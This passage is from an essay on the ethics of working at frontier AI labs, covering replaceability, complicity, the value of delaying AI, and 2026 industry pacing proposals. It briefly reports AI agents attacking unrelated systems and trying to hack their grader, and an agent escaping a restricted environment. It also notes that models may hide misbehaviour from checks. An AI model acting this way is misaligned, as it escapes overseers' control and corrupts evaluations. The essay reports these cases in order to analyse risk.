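The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, set out the best-known version of the argument. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. If her replacement would save nine, Sophie's own contribution is one life a week. He then applies the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give away much of her salary:

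1. Many people want the job, so if Sophie turns it down, the company will hire someone else.
2. The replacement would do at least as much harm as Sophie.
3. So nobody is worse off because Sophie took the job.
4. Sophie will also do some good that the replacement wouldn't, in this case by donating.
5. So taking the job is better than taking a harmless one in which she would do less good.

MacAskill doesn't apply this argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man. He also admits that a worker sometimes changes who gets hurt, as when a trader speculates on different crops than a replacement would. Speeding up AI is more like emitting carbon dioxide, because it affects everyone no matter who does it.

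The first two steps are weak for AI jobs, because the company may not find anyone else, and if it does, the replacement may be slower.

### How many jobs does one applicant add?

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* answers this with textbook supply and demand. One more willing worker makes hiring slightly cheaper. Employers respond by creating a few more jobs, while some other workers respond to the lower pay by going elsewhere. Total employment therefore rises by some fraction of a person, n, between 0 and 1:

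n = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

When pay falls by 1%, employers increase hiring by e_d percent and e_s percent of workers leave.

Suppose 10,000 engineers work in a field for $500,000 a year each, with e_d at 0.5 and e_s at 1.5. One more engineer lowers pay by 0.005%, or $25 a year. Employers then create a quarter of a job on average, so for every four people who enter the field, it gains about one engineer and about three go elsewhere.

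The size of n depends on the work. 80,000 Hours expects it to be below a half where people have skills they can easily use elsewhere, as in banking. It is probably higher where people badly want that kind of work, and close to one in very specialised posts. It is about zero where the number of places is fixed, as with medical training in Britain. By this reasoning, n should be low for sales staff, who can sell other software, and higher for researchers who only want to train frontier models. But a shortage of chips would lower n for researchers, since a company has little reason to hire people whose ideas it can't test.

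Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objects that some employers don't fill a fixed number of posts. He says the trading firm Jane Street hires everyone it finds who is good enough, so each person who joins increases its staff by one. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF, replied that somebody has to decide what counts as good enough. As more people enter the field, firms can gradually raise that standard, which moves the result back towards the supply-and-demand answer. In the same discussion, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed that n is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

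### The last person in the chain

When someone takes a job, the runner-up takes another job and displaces someone there, who does the same in turn. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". Suppose a candidate joins OpenAI. The runner-up goes to Anthropic, the person Anthropic would have hired goes to Meta, and the engineer Meta would have hired goes to a bank. All three AI companies have filled their posts, and the field has lost only the engineer at the bank. The new OpenAI employee should therefore compare themselves with that engineer, who is probably weaker than the runner-up.

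Including this difference in quality gives

k = 1 − (1 − n) × q

where q is how much the person who leaves the field would have contributed, as a fraction of what the new employee contributes. With n at 0.25 and q at 0.9, k is about 0.33, so an engineer who adds three hours of progress makes a difference of about one hour. If the engineer is so good that q is only 0.5, k rises to 0.63. This k covers the whole field, so anyone who uses it shouldn't count the displaced candidates again when estimating s.

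The same discount applies to the good a job does. If the runner-up for a safety post would have done nine tenths of the work, the person who gets it adds only the last tenth, unless the runner-up then does useful safety work elsewhere. Someone who multiplies the harm by k but takes credit for all the good will find that almost any job looks worth taking. (Donations are different, because few replacements would make them.)

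### How scarce are the people?

In July 2025, Meta was reportedly offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a commentary on the AI talent market, reports that Sam Altman confirmed Meta was making offers. An Anthropic co-founder called the sums cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

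Meta would have no reason to make even a much smaller offer if the next candidate on its list could do nearly the same work. A headhunter told 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training effort. They have learned from expensive failures which model sizes, data mixtures and training methods work. If one of them left AI, their employer could replace them only with someone else from that group, so the field would lose nearly everything that person contributes.

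High pay partly reflects rivalry, though. Companies may bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. A company might pay $100 million to avoid falling behind even if the hire would barely affect how soon the world's best model appears.

Much of the hiring just moves people between companies. Meta took on 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟钧渤, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and was reported to be joining OpenAI two days later. These moves don't add researchers to the field, but recruiting from outside does. 钟钧渤 cites a count of more than 80 professors who left American universities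 for four frontier companies.

A move between rivals can still speed up AI, because researchers take what they know with them. After Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, ByteDance quickly improved its image and video models, according to 华尔街见闻. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in the interview. These effects belong in s, and they can make changing employers harmful even when k is close to zero.

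There is also good evidence from outside AI that employees are hard to replace. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of German workers. On average, the remaining staff got higher wages and were more likely to stay, which suggests that employers couldn't easily hire equivalent people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2017), an earlier account of this research, adds that firms hired more outsiders, and raised pay less, where many local workers had the right qualifications. The workers who died already knew their employers' business, so the study is better evidence about quitting than about refusing an offer. Even if k is low when an engineer joins, it may be higher three years later.

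### What high pay says about everyone else

The average employee at a frontier company is also very well paid. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). OpenAI's British company paid its 110 staff an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, about two thirds of it in shares. The average was £1.1 million the year before. The London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) reports that the highest packages went to researchers.

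These averages are weak evidence of whether a salesperson is hard to replace. A few enormous pay packages can raise the average, and shares granted when a company was worth less can make ordinary staff rich. High pay may even be a sign that staff are easy to replace. If a company pays its sales or operations staff more than it needs to, far more qualified people will apply than it has posts for. One more applicant then doesn't add a job, and n is close to zero.

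Ordinary engineers are probably harder to replace than sales staff but easier to replace than leading researchers. The AI start-up Serval was offering $30,000 signing bonuses and $30,000 referral bonuses as it tried to fill 100 engineering posts in autumn 2026 (Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026)). That suggests engineers are scarce, but far less so than people who can lead a training run.

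Hiring volumes are harder to interpret. Anthropic grew by about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it can evidently find acceptable people for most posts, which suggests each hire is replaceable. But a company growing that fast may also create an extra post for a good candidate instead of turning someone else away. How long a post has been open would be better evidence than pay or growth, and a candidate can ask the recruiter.

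### Why 80,000 Hours discounts the argument

80,000 Hours gives replaceability little weight in its guide to frontier companies. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. The organisation also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

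80,000 Hours used to rely on this argument more. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Todd apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of it, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The argument shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks. Even if the true effect is half as large, a worker in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

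This is a good answer to anyone who sets k to zero, but the point about salaries is much weaker outside research and engineering. Replaceability is hard to model, but that is no reason to ignore it, because ignoring it amounts to setting k to one. Christiano made a similar point to Kuhn, that when a labour market is hard to understand, it is sensible to start from the ordinary economic estimate rather than assume that one more applicant means one more worker. For most jobs, trying both 0.2 and 0.8 is more honest than choosing either extreme. Even that fourfold range is narrower than the uncertainty about how much harm a day of acceleration does.

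### George and the weapons job

Suppose k is zero, or negative because the replacement would be more reckless. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973, and MacAskill retells it. George, a chemist, deeply opposes chemical weapons. A weapons factory offers him a job, and he learns that if he refuses, it will go to someone who would do the work far more zealously. George could therefore slow the weapons' development by taking the job. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest moral commitments.

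Williams thought that preventing harm can sometimes matter more than avoiding doing harm oneself. In another of his cases, Jim can save 19 prisoners by killing one who would have died anyway, and Williams thought Jim probably should. He objected to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results overall, because it makes such choices look easy.

MacAskill replies that George's objection doesn't apply to everyone. Some people have no deep commitment against the job, and others are mistaken about what their commitment requires. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. Similarly, someone who opposes AI companies only because they increase the risk of catastrophe should take a job that reduces it. This reply doesn't work for someone whose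 commitment is never to help build a machine that could kill everyone, because that person hasn't made a mistake about the facts.

George's case also differs from most AI jobs because he would do the work less well than his rival, which is why taking the job helps. A frontier company usually makes an offer because it expects the candidate to do the work better than the runner-up. To be in George's position, an engineer would have to be slower than the replacement, perhaps deliberately. Oskar Schindler ran his munitions factories inefficiently on purpose while protecting 1,200 Jewish workers from the Nazis. An engineer who tried this at an AI company would have to deceive colleagues for years, and would probably lose the job to somebody faster.

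### Complicity

On one view, people who knowingly contribute to what a group does share responsibility for it, even if the group didn't need them. Suppose ten people push a car off a cliff onto a house, when six would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without them, but if that were an excuse, nobody would be to blame for destroying the house. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hit man who is about to shoot someone, where it would still be wrong for another person to shoot the victim just before he does.

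Sharing responsibility can make it easier to ignore. An article on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog discusses people who work in finance so they can donate. They can feel wholly responsible for the good their money does, while the harm feels less personal because a whole industry shares responsibility for it.

Complicity is more useful for choosing between jobs when it is treated as a matter of degree. Subscribers pay for frontier research and a caterer feeds the people who do it, so if any contribution makes a person complicit, nearly everyone is. The degree depends on how closely the work is tied to the danger, how much the worker knows and what else they could have done. A pre-training engineer is then much more complicit than a caterer, and a marketer is somewhere in between.

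People who refuse these jobs can also have an effect as a group. If 1,000 engineers stay away and n is 0.25, the field loses about 250 people. Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey says it would have a good cultural effect if all conscientious people refused capabilities work until there was a better plan for alignment, and that people who take such jobs undermine that effect. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can count this as another harm of joining. The size of that harm depends on whether anyone notices who stays away.

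### A small chance of a very large harm

Suppose again that a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An engineer who brings the frontier forward by one hour then raises that chance by about one in a million, and will almost certainly never find out whether the hour made a difference.

One way to judge this risk is by the average number of deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing more than eight billion people works out to over 8,000 deaths, which is not a small harm. Another way is by each person's risk, which rises by only one in a million, about as much as on a long car journey. We let drivers impose small risks on pedestrians, but pedestrians also benefit from roads, governments set the rules, and one bad driver can't kill everybody. Most of the people the engineer puts at risk have never had a say.

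The small probability is therefore a poor excuse for taking the job, but it isn't a reason to refuse it either, because the same multiplication applies to safety work. Someone who lowers the chance of catastrophe by two in a million saves more than 16,000 lives on average. The high stakes increase both the expected harm and the expected benefit, and make a careless estimate more harmful.

### Doing harm in order to do good

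Many people think that doing slightly more good than harm isn't enough to justify taking a job. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the benefits seem larger. Such a job may violate people's rights, damage the worker's character and reputation, and make it more acceptable for others to take harmful jobs. People also tend to overestimate the benefits, and there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good. Even convinced consequentialists should allow that they may be wrong, since only about 24% of professional philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

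The article allows exceptions and gives rough thresholds for them. Many people think benefits can justify serious harm if they are large enough, perhaps 100 times the harm. A strong consequentialist might accept 10 times, and a strict believer in moral rules might require 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough, but the article generally advises against the job if the people harmed haven't consented.

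At a threshold of two to five times, the engineer who adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe has to lower that chance by two to five in a million in other ways. At 100 times, the engineer has to lower it by one in 10,000. Nobody at the company wants a catastrophe, so it would be a side effect, but the people at risk haven't consented. On a strict reading, the higher threshold therefore applies, and few ordinary engineering jobs could meet it.

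### A marketer and an engineer

The consequentialist reply to all these objections is to consider what the people at risk would want. MacAskill argues that if the people whom climate change will harm most understood the facts, they would want Sophie to take the petrochemical job, because she would make nobody worse off and might help them. Refusing would keep her conscience clear but could leave them worse off than if she took the job. This is persuasive when the facts are as he describes them. But people at risk from AI would first want to know whether the candidate would work faster than the replacement, and what good the candidate would do that the replacement wouldn't.

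A marketer who writes about minor product features probably has a low k and speeds up the frontier by minutes at most. To a consequentialist, a modest but reliable benefit could justify the job. George's objection depends more on what the marketer believes. A marketer who thinks the product endangers everyone but tells customers every day that it is safe acts against their own convictions, even if the advertisements have little effect.

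The two ways of thinking lead to different judgments about engineers. A consequentialist sees a big difference between an average engineer, whom the company could replace with little loss, and one of the few people who can lead a training run. On this view, the leader has far more reason to refuse, because "someone else would do it" is mostly false in their case. Someone who thinks like George would see much less difference, since both engineers would be knowingly helping to build something they fear.

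## Is faster progress harmful on balance?

An engineer who speeds up frontier AI by an hour does harm only if people would have used that hour well. The examples have mostly assumed that a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which makes v, the harm of one day's acceleration, about a 27-in-a-million added chance of catastrophe. That figure is illustrative, and people disagree even about whether v is positive.

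Faster progress also brings medicines and wealth sooner. These benefits belong in v, so an applicant shouldn't count them again in b, the other good a job does.

### What people could do with more time

Some safety work takes weeks or years no matter how much money a company has. For example, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

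AI can help with safety research, but Chan and colleagues think it may help capabilities research more. Engineers can quickly check whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but it is harder to check whether a model has become more honest, because one that hides its misbehaviour also scores well. Speeding up both kinds of research might still be good if defences arrived first, for example if AI could predict biological attacks before it could help anyone carry them out.

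Institutions are harder to speed up than research. People already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. With faster progress, workers may lose their jobs before they can retrain, and officials may pass hasty laws that nobody can enforce. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that fast progress could also push governments to act sooner, as Claude Mythos did.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives an example of capabilities getting ahead of control. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, though they did little damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. This is one person's guess about a competitor's agents, although he says similar, milder incidents have happened at Anthropic. If he is right, a delay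 of even a few months would be valuable, because researchers could use it to work out why agents behave like this before the damage becomes serious.

### How an overhang builds up

Delay can also make later progress more sudden. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at 729 times today's effective compute, and that chips and software each improve threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year and reaches the dangerous level in three years. Now suppose governments ban research on better training methods for two years, but companies keep buying chips.

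| Time from today | Chips | Effective compute, no ban | Ban, then researchers catch up in six months | Ban, and researchers never catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 years (ban ends) | 9 | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| 2.5 years | 16 | 243 | 243 | 27 |
| 3 years | 27 | 729 | 729 | 81 |
| 4 years | 81 | – | – | 729 |

If researchers catch up, effective compute grows 27-fold in six months instead of the usual threefold, and AI becomes dangerous on the same date as it would have without the ban. Because of the ban, people spend two years with weak models and lose much of the time they would have had with strong ones. If researchers never catch up, the ban delays the danger by a year, and later progress is no faster than usual.

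There is some reason to expect progress to catch up after a delay, because the largest algorithmic gains are easier to notice with more chips. Companies could also prepare during the wait. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that companies could spend a limit on pre-training finding better ways to train. But researchers also learn by running large experiments, which a strict ban would prevent.

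An overhang also requires spare chips. Frontier companies had few in late 2026, when Anthropic was paying high prices to rent more at short notice. A government could limit chips and training together, which would prevent most of the build-up in the example.

If one person turns down a job, others will most likely make up part of the delay later. That lowers v, but v becomes negative only if the time lost later is worth more than the time gained now. Suppose the refusal gives the world an extra day with weak models but takes away half a day with strong ones. If a day of safety work on strong models is worth three on weak ones, the refusal does slightly more harm than good.

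### Better models to study and fewer competitors

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no system resembling general AI to study, so they worked mostly on theory and small experiments. Critics of a pause think safety research without strong models looks like this. Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology with bacteria.

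This is an argument for reaching useful models quickly and then slowing down. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn plenty from today's models about what goes wrong in AI and why. If so, they have much less to gain from hurrying towards stronger models than they had in 2023.

The number of competitors matters because three companies can agree on safety rules more easily than thirty. Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year, so a leader that waits gives other companies time to catch up. At the median rate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis, a 16-fold drop each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost a follower about $60 million a year from now, even if chips didn't improve.

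But this happens only if the others keep going while the leader waits. If all the leading companies slow down, followers have less to copy. Speeding up AI through publicity or fundraising can also attract new competitors, as DeepSeek's success may have done.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In early 2023, OpenAI argued for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems instead of working in secret and releasing one very powerful system. It said this would let people get used to AI, find its faults in real use and write rules while mistakes still did little harm. OpenAI also favoured reaching AGI relatively soon, partly because less spare computing power (a smaller "compute overhang") would have built up by then, which would make the later stages of AI progress slower.

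Critics reply that OpenAI's releases brought in the money to buy far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. Chips in constant use aren't an overhang, so OpenAI's argument is consistent. But its orders encourage suppliers to build more factories, and a faster-growing supply of chips shortens the last stages of development, when extra time may be most useful.

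Gradual release doesn't require fast development, because a company can release each model in small steps and still wait before training the next one. People who plan careful releases can therefore do good without speeding up development. Those who bring the next training run forward leave less time to learn from the last release.

### What one day is worth

If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, a day's delay that lowers its chance by 27 in a million saves about 225,000 lives on average.

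The day also costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths, getting it a day earlier could save up to 170,000 people. Putting both effects together gives

v = 8.2 billion × r / 365 − 170,000 × h

where r is the fall in the chance of catastrophe from a year's delay and h is the share of today's deaths that AI would prevent.

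| A year's delay changes the chance of catastrophe by | Change from one day, per million | v in lives, if AI would prevent all deaths (h = 1) | v in lives, if it would prevent a tenth (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 percentage points | −274 | 2.1 million | 2.2 million |
| −1 point | −27 | 55,000 | 208,000 |
| −0.1 point | −2.7 | −148,000 | 5,000 |
| +1 point (delay backfires) | +27 | −395,000 | −242,000 |

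With h at 1, faster progress becomes harmful on balance once a year's delay lowers the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points, which is uncomfortably close to the one point often used as an example. If a year's delay does lower the risk by one point, an additional technical employee who moves the frontier forward by three hours a year would do harm equivalent to losing about 7,000 lives at h = 1 and 26,000 at h = 0.1.

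Several of the table's simplifications matter. AI that causes a catastrophe won't cure anyone, so a 20% chance of catastrophe cuts the benefit of an earlier date by a fifth. Most people who die on a given day are old. Unless AI can make them young again, saving them adds fewer years of life per person than preventing a catastrophe that kills everyone, including children. The table also leaves out illness and poverty that faster progress could relieve, which would add to its benefit.

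Counting future generations could change the answer most. If it matters that future people would never be born, human extinction is far worse than 8.2 billion deaths. Slowing AI progress could then be worth much more than the medicines it delays, even if it reduced extinction risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year. This argument is weaker for catastrophes that humanity would survive.

### How other people have done the sum

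Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential early book on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, considers only those alive today. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If AI medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building AI immediately, with a chance x that it kills everyone at once, then gives a longer life on average than never building it if

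(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

We can infer little from this about the value of a single day, because someone who turns down a job isn't choosing between AI now and no AI ever. Bostrom next models how long to wait while safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best wait is usually a few years at most. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Waiting is worth more to people who care less about the distant future, or who wouldn't gamble the years they have for a chance at centuries. It is worth less if AI would also make life much better.

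However, the model overstates the harm of a short delay by roughly a factor of three. It gives everyone a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 205 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The error shrinks over longer delays as today's young people grow old.

Bostrom doesn't present his result as final. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from the perspective of minimising extinction risk, but left this out to keep the paper from getting longer. His 2003 work shows that once future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

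Economists' conclusions depend on where they think the danger comes from. In a 2020 model that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity can already build technologies capable of destroying it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can shorten this dangerous period, even if it raises the risk at first. Charles Jones's 2024 model gives AI a constant yearly chance of causing extinction while it makes people richer. In that model, the best time to stop depends heavily on how much people still value extra wealth once they are rich, and people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer.

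The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether faster progress in general benefits humanity. If every future advance came a year sooner, humanity would seem to gain a year at its most advanced level. But if technology will cause humanity's end, that may also come a year sooner, which would cancel the gain. Ord suggests paying more attention to which kinds of progress come first. For someone choosing a job, this favours work on defences over work that makes every model more capable.

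In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group, is more concerned with how people approach the question. She has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow down some AI research, but thinks the first guess should be "probably". She objects that AI safety researchers put enormous effort into technical problems that look nearly impossible, yet dismiss slowing down because it looks difficult. This is a good reason to study ways of slowing AI down, but it doesn't establish how much a day of delay would be worth.

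### A day now and a day near the danger

Speeding up AI progress by a day brings dangerous AI a day closer, whether the speedup happens now or just before AI becomes dangerous. If it happens now, the lost day is one with today's models, and the later stages start sooner but last just as long. A speedup in the last stage instead removes a day with models that are nearly dangerous. Either way, there is one less day to pass laws and finish security projects, but alignment research may lose more from the later speedup.

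Bostrom builds this difference into his model. He expects moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, then very rapid progress for a few weeks or months once researchers can test the real system. Fast progress might continue for about a year before slowing. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. In one scenario with AGI five years away, the best plan can be to launch it after only 1.3 years.

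The plan works only if somebody can make the pause happen. A worker who speeds up AI today can't control whether companies will pause later, and competition may be fiercer by then. If they don't pause, humanity loses a day early on and gets nothing in return. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

AI's help with research makes the comparison harder. If progress speeds up because AI does more of the work, a company that is a day ahead gets that help a day sooner, so it stays a day ahead. If progress speeds up for another reason, such as a larger supply of chips, the same lead shrinks to half a day when the pace doubles. The later period also becomes shorter in calendar time, which leaves fewer days to test the models and makes each day more valuable.

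By late 2026, it has become much harder to argue that speeding up AI does little harm because the dangerous period is far away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people, could arrive before most institutions are ready. Given the doubling in pace that METR has since found at Anthropic, a day lost in 2026 may already be one of the later, more valuable days.

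One percentage point a year is therefore a reasonable starting value for r. It would be right if, for example, the chance of catastrophe were 10% and an extra year of work cut it to 9%. Values of 0.1 and 10 are sensible low and high cases, and a negative value is also worth trying for people who find the overhang argument convincing. For someone who counts only people alive today and expects AI to end nearly all disease, the low case makes v negative. For most other combinations of assumptions, v is positive, but the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

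### What company leaders proposed in 2026

Some of the people with the most to gain from faster progress now say it should slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Amodei went further in September. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed three steps:

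1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to how fast AI can progress without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two need competitors and governments.

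On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and limit how fast AI improves itself. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He also admits that being the leading company "accelerates the field", although he thinks it helps Anthropic persuade others to adopt safer practices.

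Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

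They suggest measuring perplexity, which is based on pre-training loss, as Pachocki had proposed the week before. Companies would agree on common limits, and each would promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss alone has serious drawbacks.

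A limit like this ties the length of a delay to evidence about safety. Bostrom's model supports this approach, because when he adds safety tests, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than launching on any fixed date. But the tests he imagines are crude, and while they can usually identify a terrible system, they can't reliably distinguish a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 20% chance. The plan also fails if a company ignores the results.

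### What the proposals imply about delay

If Amodei's belief about an extra year or two is correct, v could be large. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and two years of slower progress would halve it. Each year is then worth 2.5 percentage points, and each day about 560,000 lives, more than three times the number of people who die in a day. If the chance is only 2%, halving it over two years is worth half a point a year, less than the break-even value at h = 1. So you can't tell how much someone thinks a day is worth from their call for a slowdown alone.

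Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, thinks a year or two won't be enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without letting China win.

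Lifland sounds more worried than Amodei, but his v isn't necessarily higher. If removing a 20% risk takes two years of work, each year removes ten percentage points, but if it takes 20 years, each year removes only one. The 20-year case justifies a much longer slowdown, but an employee who shortens it by a day does less harm.

The companies have so far done less than their statements suggest. Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the real delay is shorter. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by a little over two days, and a 90-day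 wait delays it by 15.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the promise is far too small. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, he thought Anthropic was offering to slow to 50, but he now thinks 85 is closer, and he wants the car to stop. His criticism is strongest if the danger is only a few model generations away, because even six generations with a 14-day wait each would add at most 84 days.

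If Anthropic's six-week postponement delayed the whole frontier by six weeks, it would cancel out more than 300 years of work by an average additional technical employee. It probably delays the frontier by much less, because Anthropic can use the chips for other research and OpenAI can continue its own work. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. People who decide when to start or stop a training run can clearly affect the pace of AI far more than people who make one slightly more efficient.

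The companies' motives are open to doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A company in the lead may like rules that keep its rivals behind it. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem to think its plans would hurt it much. But a selfish motive doesn't make the argument for delay wrong, and neither company needed to admit that its own work could be dangerous.

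If companies ever adopt limits that hold them back, the effect of many jobs will change. An engineer who makes pre-training more efficient won't bring the next model forward if the company has to wait for its safety team anyway, although the savings may go into something else. If the limit covers only pre-training, they would probably go into reinforcement learning, so engineers who improve it could speed up AI more than before. Safety researchers would also affect how soon the company moves on, because it would need their results to pass the limit.

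## Can a careful employer or influence from inside outweigh the harm?

A job that speeds up AI can still be worth taking if it does enough other good (factor b in the estimate). A technical employee who speeds up AI by three hours a year has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 3.4 in a million each year to offset the harm, again assuming that a year's delay lowers that chance by one percentage point. Safety staff can hope to do this through their own work. Other employees usually hope to do it by helping a company that is more careful than its rivals, by influencing its decisions, or by using the skills and money they gain.

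### The case for backing a careful leader

The argument for helping a careful company succeed has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this company takes part.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends on how carefully the first companies behave.
3. This company is more careful than its rivals, and will still be when caution costs it most.
4. It can do more good at the frontier than from behind it.
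5. The worker helps this company more than its rivals.

80,000 Hours uses examples to illustrate the fourth premise. A leading company can study dangerous models before anyone else has them, warn others about what it finds, and use its models to build defences. It can also set an example for other companies. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, with rules for handling more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within a year.

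If all five premises are true, sales and pre-training jobs do good because they help the company win. The jobs that speed the company up most may even do the most good. But staff at every company can believe the first premise and use it to justify racing. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

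### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster.

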